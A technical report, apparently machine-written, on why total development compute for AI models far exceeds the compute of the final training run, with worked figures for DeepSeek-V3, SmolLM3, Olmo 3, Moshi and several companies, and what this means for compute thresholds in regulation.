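# Final-run compute and total development compute: why new model components cost more than their last training run shows, and what this means for compute-based rules

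## What a final training run is, and what its cost leaves out

DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is known largely for its training cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts that cost at $5.576 million, usually rounded to $6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Most of the total, $5.328 million, went on a first stage of training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). Training the model to handle longer texts cost another $238,000, and the last stage cost about $10,000. The total covers only the "official training" and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The company gave no figure for that earlier work.

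Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through it. Developers do this on graphics processors (GPUs), and the amount of processing is usually called "compute". The **final run** includes every stage of training that produced the weights a developer released. All other computing in the project, including experiments, tuning, failed runs, debugging and evaluations, is **development compute**. **Total compute** is the final run's compute plus development compute.

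Published figures usually cover only the final run. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found this to be true of the environmental reporting on Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma and earlier models from their own institute. A fixed multiplier would not correct for the omission, because in the projects with detailed records, development compute ranges from a little over half to more than twenty times the compute of the final run.

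### From first idea to release

SmolLM3 is a useful example because its makers published both the chip time they used and the mistakes they made. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face made the model, which has 3 billion parameters (also called weights). The company wanted a model that could run on a phone and still handle several languages, mathematics, code and long documents, and it had about three months to build it. It used Llama's architecture and already had a working recipe from its previous model, which was roughly half the size. Even so, the team wrote that "scaling up meant revalidating everything".

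The team revalidated by running more than a hundred **ablations**, which are runs that remove or change one element of a design to measure what that element contributes. It changed one thing at a time, held the rest constant, kept the change if it helped, and tested the next idea against the improved version. Intuition is a poor substitute for these tests. For example, training on an archive of scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the archive looks like ideal training text.

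Testing every idea at full size would take far too much compute, so most of the architecture tests trained a stand-in with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens of text. One such test kept eight H100 chips busy for a day and a half, or about 300 **GPU-hours** (a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, a GPU-year one chip for a year). The main run later took more than 900 times as many. A small run used to predict how a larger one will behave is called a **proxy run**. The makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, did some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts at small scale can safely be discarded, but a change that helps needs a longer test on something closer to the real model before anyone should rely on it, so good ideas take more compute to check.

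Once a design is settled, developers begin tuning, which means searching for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, separate this structured search from free-ranging experiments with architecture and technique. Those experiments are **exploration**, the part of development compute used to find out what works. Tuning is also part of development compute, but unlike exploration, it requires a design that already works.

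By the definition above, abandoned training counts as development compute, since it leaves nothing in the released weights. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, hit an unexpected scaling problem and started the main run again. The reset and the debugging around it used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the successful run used. DeepSeek reported no such restart for V3, so its published figure omits no compute of this kind.

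The successful run used 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours. Ablations took another 115,200. With the reset and debugging, the total came to 437,760 GPU-hours for pre-training alone.

For the later stages the record of Olmo 3 is fuller. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give a calendar for the reasoning version of their 32-billion-parameter model, which took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s:

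- Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, took about 45 days and 5.5 trillion tokens.
- Mid-training continued on 100 billion tokens per run of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code. The team did two such runs in parallel and merged the results, in a day and a half. Extending the model to long documents added about a day.
- Post-training took about nine days. It began with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, went on to preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with five days of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a reward favours the good ones.

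At $2 an hour this comes to $2.75 million, but that figure may not cover the same kinds of work as DeepSeek's $5.576 million. Ettinger and colleagues had to repeat each post-training stage with different settings, because theory offers little guidance on choosing them. For fine-tuning they tried four learning rates at once, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours, and then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming the results. The runs they didn't select are strictly development compute, but the 56 days include them. The 56 days exclude the work of finding the recipe, which the team developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied quickly to the large one.

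Evaluation, the testing of a model on benchmark questions, continues throughout development. It uses more compute in post-training because reasoning models generate long answers. Teams also run ablations again near the end, to justify a design in a paper rather than to choose one. López-Rauhut and colleagues count these late ablations, together with safety analyses before release, as a separate research phase.

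### The ratio, the multiplier and the share

Let F be the compute of the final run and T the total compute. Three quantities follow:

- the **final-to-total ratio**, r = F/T
- the **development multiplier**, 1/r = T/F, the number by which one must multiply the final-run figure to get the whole
- the **development share**, 1 − r

If r = 4%, the multiplier is 1/0.04 = 25 and the development share is 96%. For the pre-training of SmolLM3, r is 276,480/437,760, or 63%, which gives a multiplier of 1.6 and a development share of 37%. Hugging Face describes the same result by saying that ablations and debugging used more than half as much compute as the main run. That figure (58%) is development compute divided by F, and it is easy to misread as the development share.

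When r is low, a change in it looks much larger expressed as a multiplier than as a share. If r falls from 4% to 2%, the share rises from 96% to 98%, while the multiplier doubles from 25 to 50.

### Hours, dollars and operations

GPU-hours measure how long chips were in use. Most compute-based laws count something else, the **FLOP**, which is one arithmetic operation. Between the two stands **utilisation**, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job actually achieves; Olmo 3's pre-training reached 41 to 43%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money like this:

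cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They put the peak speed of an H800 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, its utilisation in pre-training mostly between 15 and 35%, and its price mostly between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Going from 35% utilisation at $1.50 to 15% at $3.00 raises the cost of the same run almost fivefold.

The estimated dollar cost of training DeepSeek-V3 depends heavily on the assumed price of GPU time. A common rule of thumb allows six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token, so pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million. The GPU-hours are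 within about a tenth of DeepSeek's own figure, but the dollar cost is roughly half of DeepSeek's because it implies a price near $1.16 per GPU-hour, while DeepSeek assumed $2.

If a change of unit rescaled F and T alike, r would stay where it was. It moves because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Denain and Wu point to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging, all of which occupy a chip without making it calculate much. An hour of development therefore contains fewer operations than an hour of the final run, and r is higher in FLOP than in chip time. If experiments reach a fraction k of the final run's utilisation, then

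r in FLOP = r ÷ (r + k(1 − r)), with r on the right-hand side in chip time.

The gap would be smaller in FLOP, although Morrison and colleagues conclude from the same observation that it would be even larger. In their count of Olmo 3, final runs took 1.49 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, so r is 17.8% and the multiplier is 5.6. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs (an assumption, only to show the size of the effect), r would rise to 30% and the multiplier would drop to 3.3.

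Dollars track chip time when everything runs on one kind of chip at one price, but not once a budget includes other things. For example, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that training text from human writers is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated text is cheap but uses a lot of it.

### Where the project begins and ends

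The ratio also depends on what T includes. At its narrowest, T covers a single **component**, a separately trained part or stage of a model. A component is **novel** when no tested recipe for it exists, so its makers must find its design and settings by experiment. The ratio can differ widely between components of one project. In the speech model Moshi, r was 15.5% for the conventional language model inside it and under 4% for the whole project.

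Synthetic data, meaning training text that other models generate, is hard to add to a project's total compute. Generating it for Olmo 3 took 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips, which Morrison and colleagues report separately because an hour on those chips is not comparable to an hour on an H100. Their carbon estimates put both on one scale, so the carbon total can include synthetic data.

| Olmo 3, by what one counts | Ratio r | Multiplier | Development share |
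|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, without synthetic data | 17.8% | 5.6 | 82.2% |
| GPU energy, without synthetic data | 19.1% | 5.2 | 80.9% |
| Operational carbon emissions, with synthetic data | 15.9% | 6.3 | 84.1% |
| FLOP, without synthetic data, if experiments ran at half the utilisation | 30% | 3.3 | 70% |

A project's compute can also include the training of other models. DeepSeek gave V3 some of its reasoning ability by distillation, training it on the outputs of a model from its R1 series. Casper and colleagues object that the $6 million excludes the compute for training R1, and they see leaving out such compute as a general way to make a model look cheap. But according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 was itself built on the base version of V3, so adding each model's full compute to the other's total would count the same pre-training twice. The total also depends on how far back the count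 goes. DeepSeek had already validated two main elements of V3's architecture in its predecessor, V2, and a count limited to the V3 project leaves out those trials.

The widest boundary in use is a company's spending over a year. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at about $5 billion, of which final runs took roughly $500 million, a ratio of 9.6%. For the final runs, Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimate, counted only the training that produced released versions and left out the "derisking runs" that prepared for them. The $5 billion also covers basic research and models that were never released. A company-year ratio therefore includes abandoned projects in the cost of developing successful models, while a project ratio leaves them out. A gap between two such figures does not necessarily mean that one developer experiments more than the other.

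A **compute threshold** is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. DeepSeek-V3's final run used about a third of that amount, so the model is below the threshold if only the final run counts, but exceeds it if the whole project counts and took a little over three times as many FLOP as the final run.

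## One project measured component by component: the Moshi speech model

Moshi is a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Kyutai, a privately funded laboratory in Paris, released it in 2024 after nine months of work. Moshi is the only project so far with a published breakdown of development compute by component. Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues its logs of 3,534 training runs, including failed ones, along with two totals for the underlying language model.

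Earlier voice assistants worked as a chain. One program transcribed the user's words, a language model wrote a reply, and another program read the reply aloud. As Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, point out, such a chain takes several seconds to answer, discards the speaker's tone of voice and assumes that people never talk over each other. Moshi takes in sound and produces sound directly, with a delay of about 200 milliseconds. Kyutai trained four modules to build it:

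- Helium, the language backbone, is an ordinary text model with 7 billion parameters. It learned from 2.1 trillion tokens of English text, and its design combines techniques that other laboratories had already published.
- Mimi, the tokenizer, turns sound into tokens and tokens back into sound. It divides each second of audio into 12.5 frames and represents each frame with eight tokens.
- The main model starts from Helium's weights and adds a smaller network that predicts the audio tokens. Its pre-training used seven million hours of audio, mixed with text so that it would keep what Helium knew. Post-training taught it to follow two speakers at once, partly from 2,000 hours of telephone calls, and fine-tuning taught it to behave like an assistant.
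- The data generator is a text-to-speech model. It turned written scripts into more than 20,000 hours of two-voice conversation, which Kyutai used to fine-tune the main model. The generator shares the main model's audio pre-training and differs from it only in the later stages.

### Where the 372 GPU-years went

The project took 3.26 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, or 372 GPU-years. About 500 chips running without a break for nine months would do the same amount of work. López-Rauhut and colleagues divided the compute by purpose, and multiplying their percentages by 372 gives the amounts in the last column:

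| Purpose | Share of total compute | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| Design and tuning | 71% | 264 |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% | 41 |
| Failed runs | 10% | 37 |
| Debugging | 3.9% | 15 |
| Final training of all four modules | under 4% | about 14 |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these shares. Its discussion puts design and tuning at 71% and ablations and safety analyses at 11%, while an earlier passage puts them at 75% and 8%. The share for final training is the same in both places.

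Design and tuning includes choosing the architecture, searching for good settings, and whole directions that Kyutai later dropped. The study doesn't give separate figures for exploration and tuning. The closest figure for exploration is in a breakdown by training stage, where early experiments with alternative architectures take 25% of the total. Exploration probably took more than that, since Kyutai also tested design choices in later runs.

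The logs include 1,472 failed runs, 42% of the total. Kyutai cancelled most of them quickly, and only four used more than a GPU-year each. There were only 80 ablation runs, but they were larger, and 13 of them used more than a GPU-year each.

The ablations used a lot of compute because many of them repeated pre-training. One tested a technique that Kyutai calls Inner Monologue, in which the model predicts the words of its reply just before it predicts the sound. To measure the technique's effect, the team had to train a version of Moshi without it. That version answered 9.2% of a set of spoken questions correctly, compared with 26.6% for the full model. Kyutai ran most of its ablations and safety analyses after it had trained the final model, and they used about three times as much compute as the final training.

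Some of the compute within the runs also went to testing. Excluding Helium's development, 90% of compute went to updating weights, 2.8% to checking progress against held-out data, and 7.2% to fuller evaluations at regular intervals. About a quarter of the evaluation compute went to generating speech samples for people to listen to.

### The ratio for each component

López-Rauhut and colleagues report the final-to-total ratio for each module and, where a module had several stages, for each stage. The multipliers follow from the ratios:

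| Module and stage | Final-to-total ratio | Development multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 0.9% | about 110 |
| Main model, pre-training | 3.9% | 26 |
| Main model, post-training | 0.9% | about 110 |
| Main model, fine-tuning | 2.0% | 50 |
| Data generator, post-training | 10.6% | 9.4 |
| Data generator, fine-tuning | 8.2% | 12 |
| Language backbone | 15.5% | 6.5 |

The backbone accounts for 14% of the project's total compute but 57% of its final-run compute. If 15.5% of the backbone's compute went on its final run, that run used 0.155 × 14%, or about 2.2% of the project's total. All the final runs together used about 3.8%, and 2.2 is about 57% of 3.8. Any module that spends a larger share of its compute on its final run than the project average will have a larger share of final-run compute than of total compute. Counting only final runs would therefore make the backbone look like the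 largest user of compute, although it used less than a quarter as much in total as the main model.

The main model, in contrast, used almost 60% of total compute but 37% of final-run compute. Final runs took 3.8% of the project's compute, so the main model's final training took 37% of that, or about 1.4% of the project. Dividing 60 by 1.4 gives a multiplier of about 43. López-Rauhut and colleagues put it at around 40, which is as precise as these rounded shares allow.

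The main model's multiplier of about 40 is well above the 26 for pre-training, although pre-training accounts for nearly all of the main model's final compute. They differ because each stage's multiplier covers only the runs in that stage. Pre-training took 35% of the project's compute, and the rest of the main model's development took another 25%. That 25% includes early experiments, which came before any of the three stages and have no final run of their own. It adds a great deal to the main model's total compute but almost nothing to its final compute, which raises the multiplier.

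The paper's appendix gives the project total in GPU-hours but has no absolute figure for any module. Applying the published shares to the total gives rough ones:

| | Total GPU-years | Final GPU-years | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language backbone | 52 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Main model | 223 | 5 | about 40 |
| Whole project | 372 | 14 | 26 |

Défossez and colleagues give Helium's size and the number of training tokens, so the figure of 8 GPU-years for its final run can be checked. Six operations per parameter per token comes to 6 × 7 billion × 2.1 trillion, or 8.8 × 10²² FLOP. Doing that in 8 GPU-years requires an H100 to run at about 35% of its peak speed, which is normal for a run of this kind.

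The 40-fold figure also depends on counting the Helium backbone separately. The main model began with Helium's weights, so its own final run was shorter than it would have been from a random start, which raises the multiplier. Strictly, the training that produced Moshi's released weights includes Helium's. If the two modules count as one, they account for 74% of the project's compute, their final compute is about 3.6%, and the multiplier falls to about 21. The 21-fold figure measures making a speech model from scratch, while the 40-fold figure measures adding speech to an existing language model.

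### Does novelty explain the difference?

López-Rauhut and colleagues believe that it does. They think a standard module needs little more than tuning, while a new one also needs exploration.

The main model and the backbone, Helium, fit this account well. The main model's multiplier is about 6.6 times Helium's. Based on the published shares, a factor of 4.3 comes from the main model's larger total compute (60% of the project against 14%), and a factor of 1.5 comes from its smaller final run (37% of final compute against 57%). Most of the difference therefore reflects additional development. With Helium's multiplier, the main model would have taken about 34 GPU-years instead of 223.

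Much of that development happened at or near full size. Runs of more than five GPU-years used 43% of the compute in the main model's pre-training, or about 56 GPU-years. There can have been at most eleven such runs, each about as large as the final one or larger. Across all modules except Helium, 19 runs of more than three GPU-years used 30% of the compute. Kyutai seems to have trained something close to the finished model several times, counting the ablations it ran afterwards. The thousands of small runs used far less compute. Runs of less than a GPU-day made up 42% of all runs, but their combined compute was negligible.

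The data generator provides a closer comparison, since it is a variant of the main model that went through the same kinds of training. Its multiplier for post-training was 9.4, against about 110 for the main model, and its multiplier for fine-tuning was 12, against 50. López-Rauhut and colleagues explain that the generator was easier to train once Kyutai had designed and trained the main model. The main model cannot have been complete by then, because the generator produced the conversations used to fine-tune it. But the architecture and the audio pre-training already existed, so Kyutai only had to modify the later stages. The same team, using the same chips in the same nine months, needed much less development compute per unit of final training compute when it was adapting something it had already built.

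López-Rauhut and colleagues group the tokenizer with the backbone as one of the "more standard modules" that "do not require exploration". Yet its ratio is 0.9%, tied with the main model's post-training for the lowest in the project and far below the backbone's 15.5%. They attribute the low ratios of both the main model and the tokenizer to the large amount of compute used in research and development, but the ratio alone can't establish that for the tokenizer.

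The difficulty is in the arithmetic of the multiplier. If D is development compute and F is the compute of the final run, then

multiplier = (F + D)/F = 1 + D/F.

A high multiplier can come from a large D or a small F. If a component's final run takes one GPU-week, 99 GPU-weeks of experiments give it a multiplier of 100, although those experiments use only about two GPU-years. The main model has a lower multiplier, about 40, but its development took roughly 218 GPU-years.

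Moshi's fine-tuning has a multiplier of 50, almost twice that of pre-training, because its final run was tiny. No single fine-tuning run used as much as a GPU-month. Ranking components by multiplier would put fine-tuning ahead of pre-training, even though all the fine-tuning of the main model, excluding failed attempts, took less than 1% of the project's compute and pre-training took 35%.

The tokenizer probably resembles fine-tuning in this respect. Helium and the main model's pre-training account for 94% of final compute, which leaves less than one GPU-year for all the other final runs combined, including the tokenizer's. López-Rauhut and colleagues also list tokenizer training among the main sources of runs below a GPU-day. They don't report the tokenizer's total compute, so we can't tell how much of its multiplier comes from a larger D and how much from a smaller F, as we can for the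 main model.

Another possible explanation for the tokenizer's figures is that it was less standard than its label suggests. Mimi began as a version of two earlier audio tokenizers, SoundStream and EnCodec, but Défossez and colleagues changed the design substantially. They added Transformer layers before and after the step that turns sound into tokens. They also trained one of the eight tokens in each frame to imitate an existing speech model, so that it would carry linguistic content. This made the tokens more useful to a language model but worsened the audio, so they separated that token from the other seven, which recovered much of the lost quality.

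An automatic test would have ruled out Kyutai's most successful change. Earlier tokenizers were trained partly to reproduce the original recording as closely as possible. Kyutai removed that objective and kept only the one in which a second network classifies audio as real or reconstructed. A standard automatic measure of quality fell from 2.82 to 1.84, while the score from human listeners rose from 58.8 to 81.0 out of 100. Other researchers had already tried this kind of training for restoring missing frequencies in recordings, but Kyutai had to experiment to find out how well it worked for a tokenizer.

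If Mimi, the tokenizer, was in fact novel, its low ratio supports the novelty explanation, but this means reclassifying a module after seeing its ratio. López-Rauhut and colleagues count the data generator among the "most innovative parts" of Moshi and the tokenizer among the standard ones. From those labels, one would expect the tokenizer to have the higher ratio, but its ratio is about a tenth of the generator's. Both exceptions have reasonable explanations. The generator may have inherited its novelty from the main model, and the tokenizer may have had a small final run or been more original than it looked. But with four modules and no measure of novelty that is independent of the outcome, such explanations are too easy to find. The comparison between the main model and the data generator is the most reliable, because it rests on the order in which Kyutai solved its problems, not on a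 judgment of how original each module was.

### What a single project can support

López-Rauhut and colleagues say the final runs took such a small share of Moshi's compute partly because Kyutai was a new laboratory when it began the project. An established laboratory can draw on earlier projects whose compute is counted elsewhere. They also point out that their logs include debugging and failed experiments, which other studies often leave out. Both points make it risky to compare Moshi's 4% with figures for other projects. They matter less for comparisons between Moshi's components, because Helium came from the same new laboratory and its ratio of 15.5% is close to the 17.8% for Olmo 3, whose developers had been building models for years.

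For Helium, however, Kyutai reported only the total development compute and the compute of the final run, so outsiders cannot tell how many runs failed or which experiments the total includes. The project-wide shares for debugging and failed runs are probably too low, because any such runs for Helium are not listed separately. If the total is incomplete, Helium's multiplier is also too low. Missing records could narrow the difference in multiplier between Helium and the main model but are very unlikely to account for all of it, because Kyutai would have to have overlooked about 300 GPU-years of work on a model for which it reported 52.

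These ratios are in chip time, and the logs don't record how efficiently each run used its chips. If all development ran at half the utilisation of final training, the multiplier in FLOP would be about 14 for the whole project, 22 for the main model and 3.7 for the backbone. The main model's multiplier would still be about six times the backbone's.

López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that the project used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity and caused emissions equivalent to 319 tonnes of carbon dioxide, including those from making the hardware. They had no power readings for individual runs, so they assumed that every chip drew 95% of its maximum power throughout. Final training accounts for about 4% of the emissions because it accounts for about 4% of the chip time, so the emissions share is not independent evidence of how much of the project's compute went to final training.

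The total also leaves out data collection and processing, so it appears to exclude the compute for transcribing seven million hours of audio and for generating the synthetic conversations, neither of which was a training run. Counting that work as development compute would lower every ratio it affects.

Moshi's total may also be too high because it includes all the compute used to explore a design that Kyutai later reused. When Kyutai announced a later speech translation model, it said the model was built on the same ideas and architecture as Moshi.

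## How large the gap is for language models and whole companies

For Moshi's language backbone, Kyutai reported only two totals. The Allen Institute's record of Olmo 3 is far more detailed. It covers models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each released in an Instruct version, which follows instructions, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Morrison and colleagues divided both the total and the final-run GPU-hours by stage, and the multipliers follow from their counts:

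| Stage of Olmo 3 | Total GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Preference tuning | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating weights | 503,000 | 36,000 | 92.9% | 14 |
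| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 910,000 | 80,000 | 91.3% | 11 |
| All stages | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

Pre-training has the lowest development share because its final runs are so long, yet experiments took 68.5% of its compute. Mid-training used 2.4 million GPU-hours for experiments with data recipes, the order of the material and the balance between subjects, and 62,000 for final runs. Some of those experiments may also have helped to choose the pre-training text, since the published figures put all data mixing in one row. If so, pre-training's development share is higher than reported and mid-training's is lower. Preference tuning's development share is almost as high as mid-training's, but its experiments used only 65,000 GPU-hours, about 1% of all development compute.

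### Why more stages mean a higher multiplier

A project's multiplier is the average of its stages' multipliers, weighted by how much final-run compute each stage used:

T/F = Σ (Fᵢ/F) × mᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the final-run compute of stage i and mᵢ is that stage's multiplier. Pre-training took 86.5% of Olmo 3's final-run compute, so it contributes 0.865 × 3.17, or about 2.7, to the total of 5.6. The other 13.5% went to later stages, which contribute the remaining 2.9. Adding a stage raises the project's multiplier whenever the stage's multiplier is above the existing average, even if its final run is short. Pre-training alone would give a multiplier of 3.2. Adding mid-training and data mixing raises it to 4.9, and adding post-training raises it to 5.6.

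Reinforcement learning used 17% of the project's GPU-hours, more than any other post-training stage. The reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, so the chips that updated the weights sat idle roughly three quarters of the time. The 32-billion-parameter Think model used 17 times as much energy as its Instruct counterpart for the post-training that the two did not share. The team had to generate long answers again for every new reward design or learning rate it tried.

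The 17.8% ratio is based on treating every released model as a final product. But the team developed its recipe on the smaller models, so someone interested only in the 32-billion-parameter models could count the smaller ones as preparation. The final runs of the 32-billion-parameter models took 1.22 million GPU-hours, or 14.7% of the total, which gives a multiplier of 6.8.

These figures exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the institute did on Frontier, an American supercomputer. It used the results for fine-tuning and preference tuning, and to remove reinforcement-learning questions that were too easy for the model. Including Frontier's 4.9 million AMD chip-hours would give a ratio of 11%, but these hours aren't directly comparable with H100 hours. Morrison and colleagues count each AMD chip as two, and each half drew about 200 watts, compared with 600 for an H100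 doing equivalent work.

Generating the data caused 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final runs and 2,757 for development. Counting data generation as development lowers the ratio from 19% to 16%. Counting it as part of the final product, because the released models learned from the data, raises the ratio to 32%. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since the compute a model uses to write text counts as training during reinforcement learning but not when the model writes training text beforehand.

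### The earlier OLMo models and a misquoted 50%

Morrison and colleagues (2026) present Olmo 3's 82.2% as a sharp rise from "∼50%" for the institute's earlier models. The 50% figure comes from *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), which covers models of up to 13 billion active parameters. In that paper, it meant that development had used half as much as the final runs. The 2026 paper restates it as half of the total, and in one passage describes development and final training as roughly equal.

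The 2025 tables support the original wording. They list 459 megawatt-hours for development and 913 for the final runs. Development therefore used 50% as much energy as final training, or 33% of the total, so r is 67% and the multiplier is 1.5. Emissions of 159 and 312 tonnes give almost the same ratio.

Even 67% is a little high by this report's definitions. The 913 megawatt-hours include about 84 for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting that energy as development lowers r to 60%.

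The GPU-hours give a similar figure but are less reliable. Development used 680,000 of 1.65 million hours, leaving 970,000 for the final runs and an r of 59%. But dividing 913 megawatt-hours by 970,000 hours gives 0.94 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, while an H100 at full power uses only 0.7, or 0.84 with the data centre's overhead. The hour count therefore probably omits some final runs, perhaps including one on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Adding those hours would raise r above 59%.

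The misquotation understates the growth in development. Development's energy use rose from half that of the final runs to more than four times that of the final runs, an eightfold increase relative to final training. If the two had started equal, the increase would have been about fourfold.

Most of the increase from 1.5 to 5.6 came from heavier experimentation in the kinds of work that the 2025 count also covered. That count already included experiments with mid-training, and Olmo 3's pre-training and mid-training had a combined multiplier of 4.9 before any post-training. The stage figures therefore only partly support Morrison and colleagues' description of the rise as "a direct consequence of adding more pipeline stages".

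Differences in how the figures were counted may also explain some of it. The 2025 totals span several generations of models, and the development figures come from two clusters in Texas and Iowa, although at least one final run took place elsewhere. The 13-billion-parameter model is a simpler case because it had only one final run. That run used 230 megawatt-hours and the 156 development runs before it used 116, so the final run's share of the total is also about 66%. The model may still have benefited from the 375 development runs on the 7-billion-parameter models.

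Researchers had raised the problem years before. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Ananya Ganesh, Andrew McCallum and Emma Strubell, who also co-authored both OLMo studies, counted 4,789 training jobs behind a single language-processing model. Around the same time, Schwartz and colleagues proposed that the compute needed for a research result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the number of examples and H is the number of experiments. Most published figures omit H. The formula is rough because it treats every experiment as a full-sized run. In the 2025 OLMo study, 813 development runs together used half as much energy as 13 final ones.

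Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022) studied the environmental impact of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The final training run made up about 31% of what they counted, which covered only part of the project.

### Estimates from company accounts

Commercial developers rarely publish logs, so estimates for them start from spending. Epoch AI's figure of about $5 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2024 is based on documents that investors received that September and journalists later saw. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024. Without this adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and the ratio 12% instead of 9.6%. Assuming three years would give $6 billion and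 8%. The documents' 2024 figures also include projections for the last quarter.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of final runs, at about $390 million out of roughly $480 million for all the models released in the period. Epoch AI assumed that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, and the $390 million comes from the middle of those ranges. The low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, though either extreme is unlikely. For the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the underlying models.

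Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later provided firmer spending figures when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Since both companies publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate the training compute of each one, convert it to dollars and compare the total with the disclosed spending. They estimated that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

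A company pays for a model's development before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu compared each period of spending with the models released in a period one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. The choice of lag matters when budgets grow quickly. If spending doubles every year, it rises by 19% a quarter, so if the true lag were two quarters instead of one, the same models should be compared with a budget about a sixth smaller. Z.ai's ratio would then be 14.6%.

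Prices and utilisation are a larger source of error. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulated calculations, varying chip price, utilisation and, where a developer had not disclosed enough, training compute. Within each calculation they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in price or utilisation therefore don't average out across models.

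The assumed ranges for price and utilisation alone put the top of the 90% interval for cost at about four times the bottom. For Z.ai, that means a ratio from about 6% to 25%, before counting any uncertainty about how much compute its models used. The article also gives two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that stage about three times as expensive.

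MiniMax's higher ratio depends heavily on Hailuo 02, its video model. The company disclosed too little for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu gave the cost of the final run a median of $18 million and a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They considered this estimate plausible partly because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the ratio falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's training from the final runs but leaves its research in the total. If Hailuo 02 is added back and everything else is held at its central value, the ratio is about 16% at the low end of Hailuo 02's cost interval and about 48% at the high end.

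The spending totals also have problems. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months plus the preceding quarter. If the nine-month figure is right and spending in the preceding quarter matched the average of the other three, the total was about $189 million and the ratio about 17%.

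For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone, which would leave $33 million of the $216 million for the half-year before. Either spending rose more than fivefold or the two analyses count different things. Z.ai's figure also covers only computing bought from other companies, so any research on its own hardware would make the true ratio lower than 12.3%.

Final runs probably took less than half of research compute at all three companies, since even with the high estimate for Hailuo 02, MiniMax's share is 48%. The differences between the companies are much less certain, and we can't use them to tell whether developers behind the frontier do less exploration.

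Morrison and colleagues see these estimates as support for their own, because 82.2% lies within the 77 to 90% that the three companies appear to spend on things other than final runs. The agreement is encouraging, given how different the methods are, but a company's yearly total covers more than one project. Olmo 3's development share by emissions is also within the range, at 84% with synthetic data included, but that figure leaves out the Allen Institute's other projects.

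### More recent accounts

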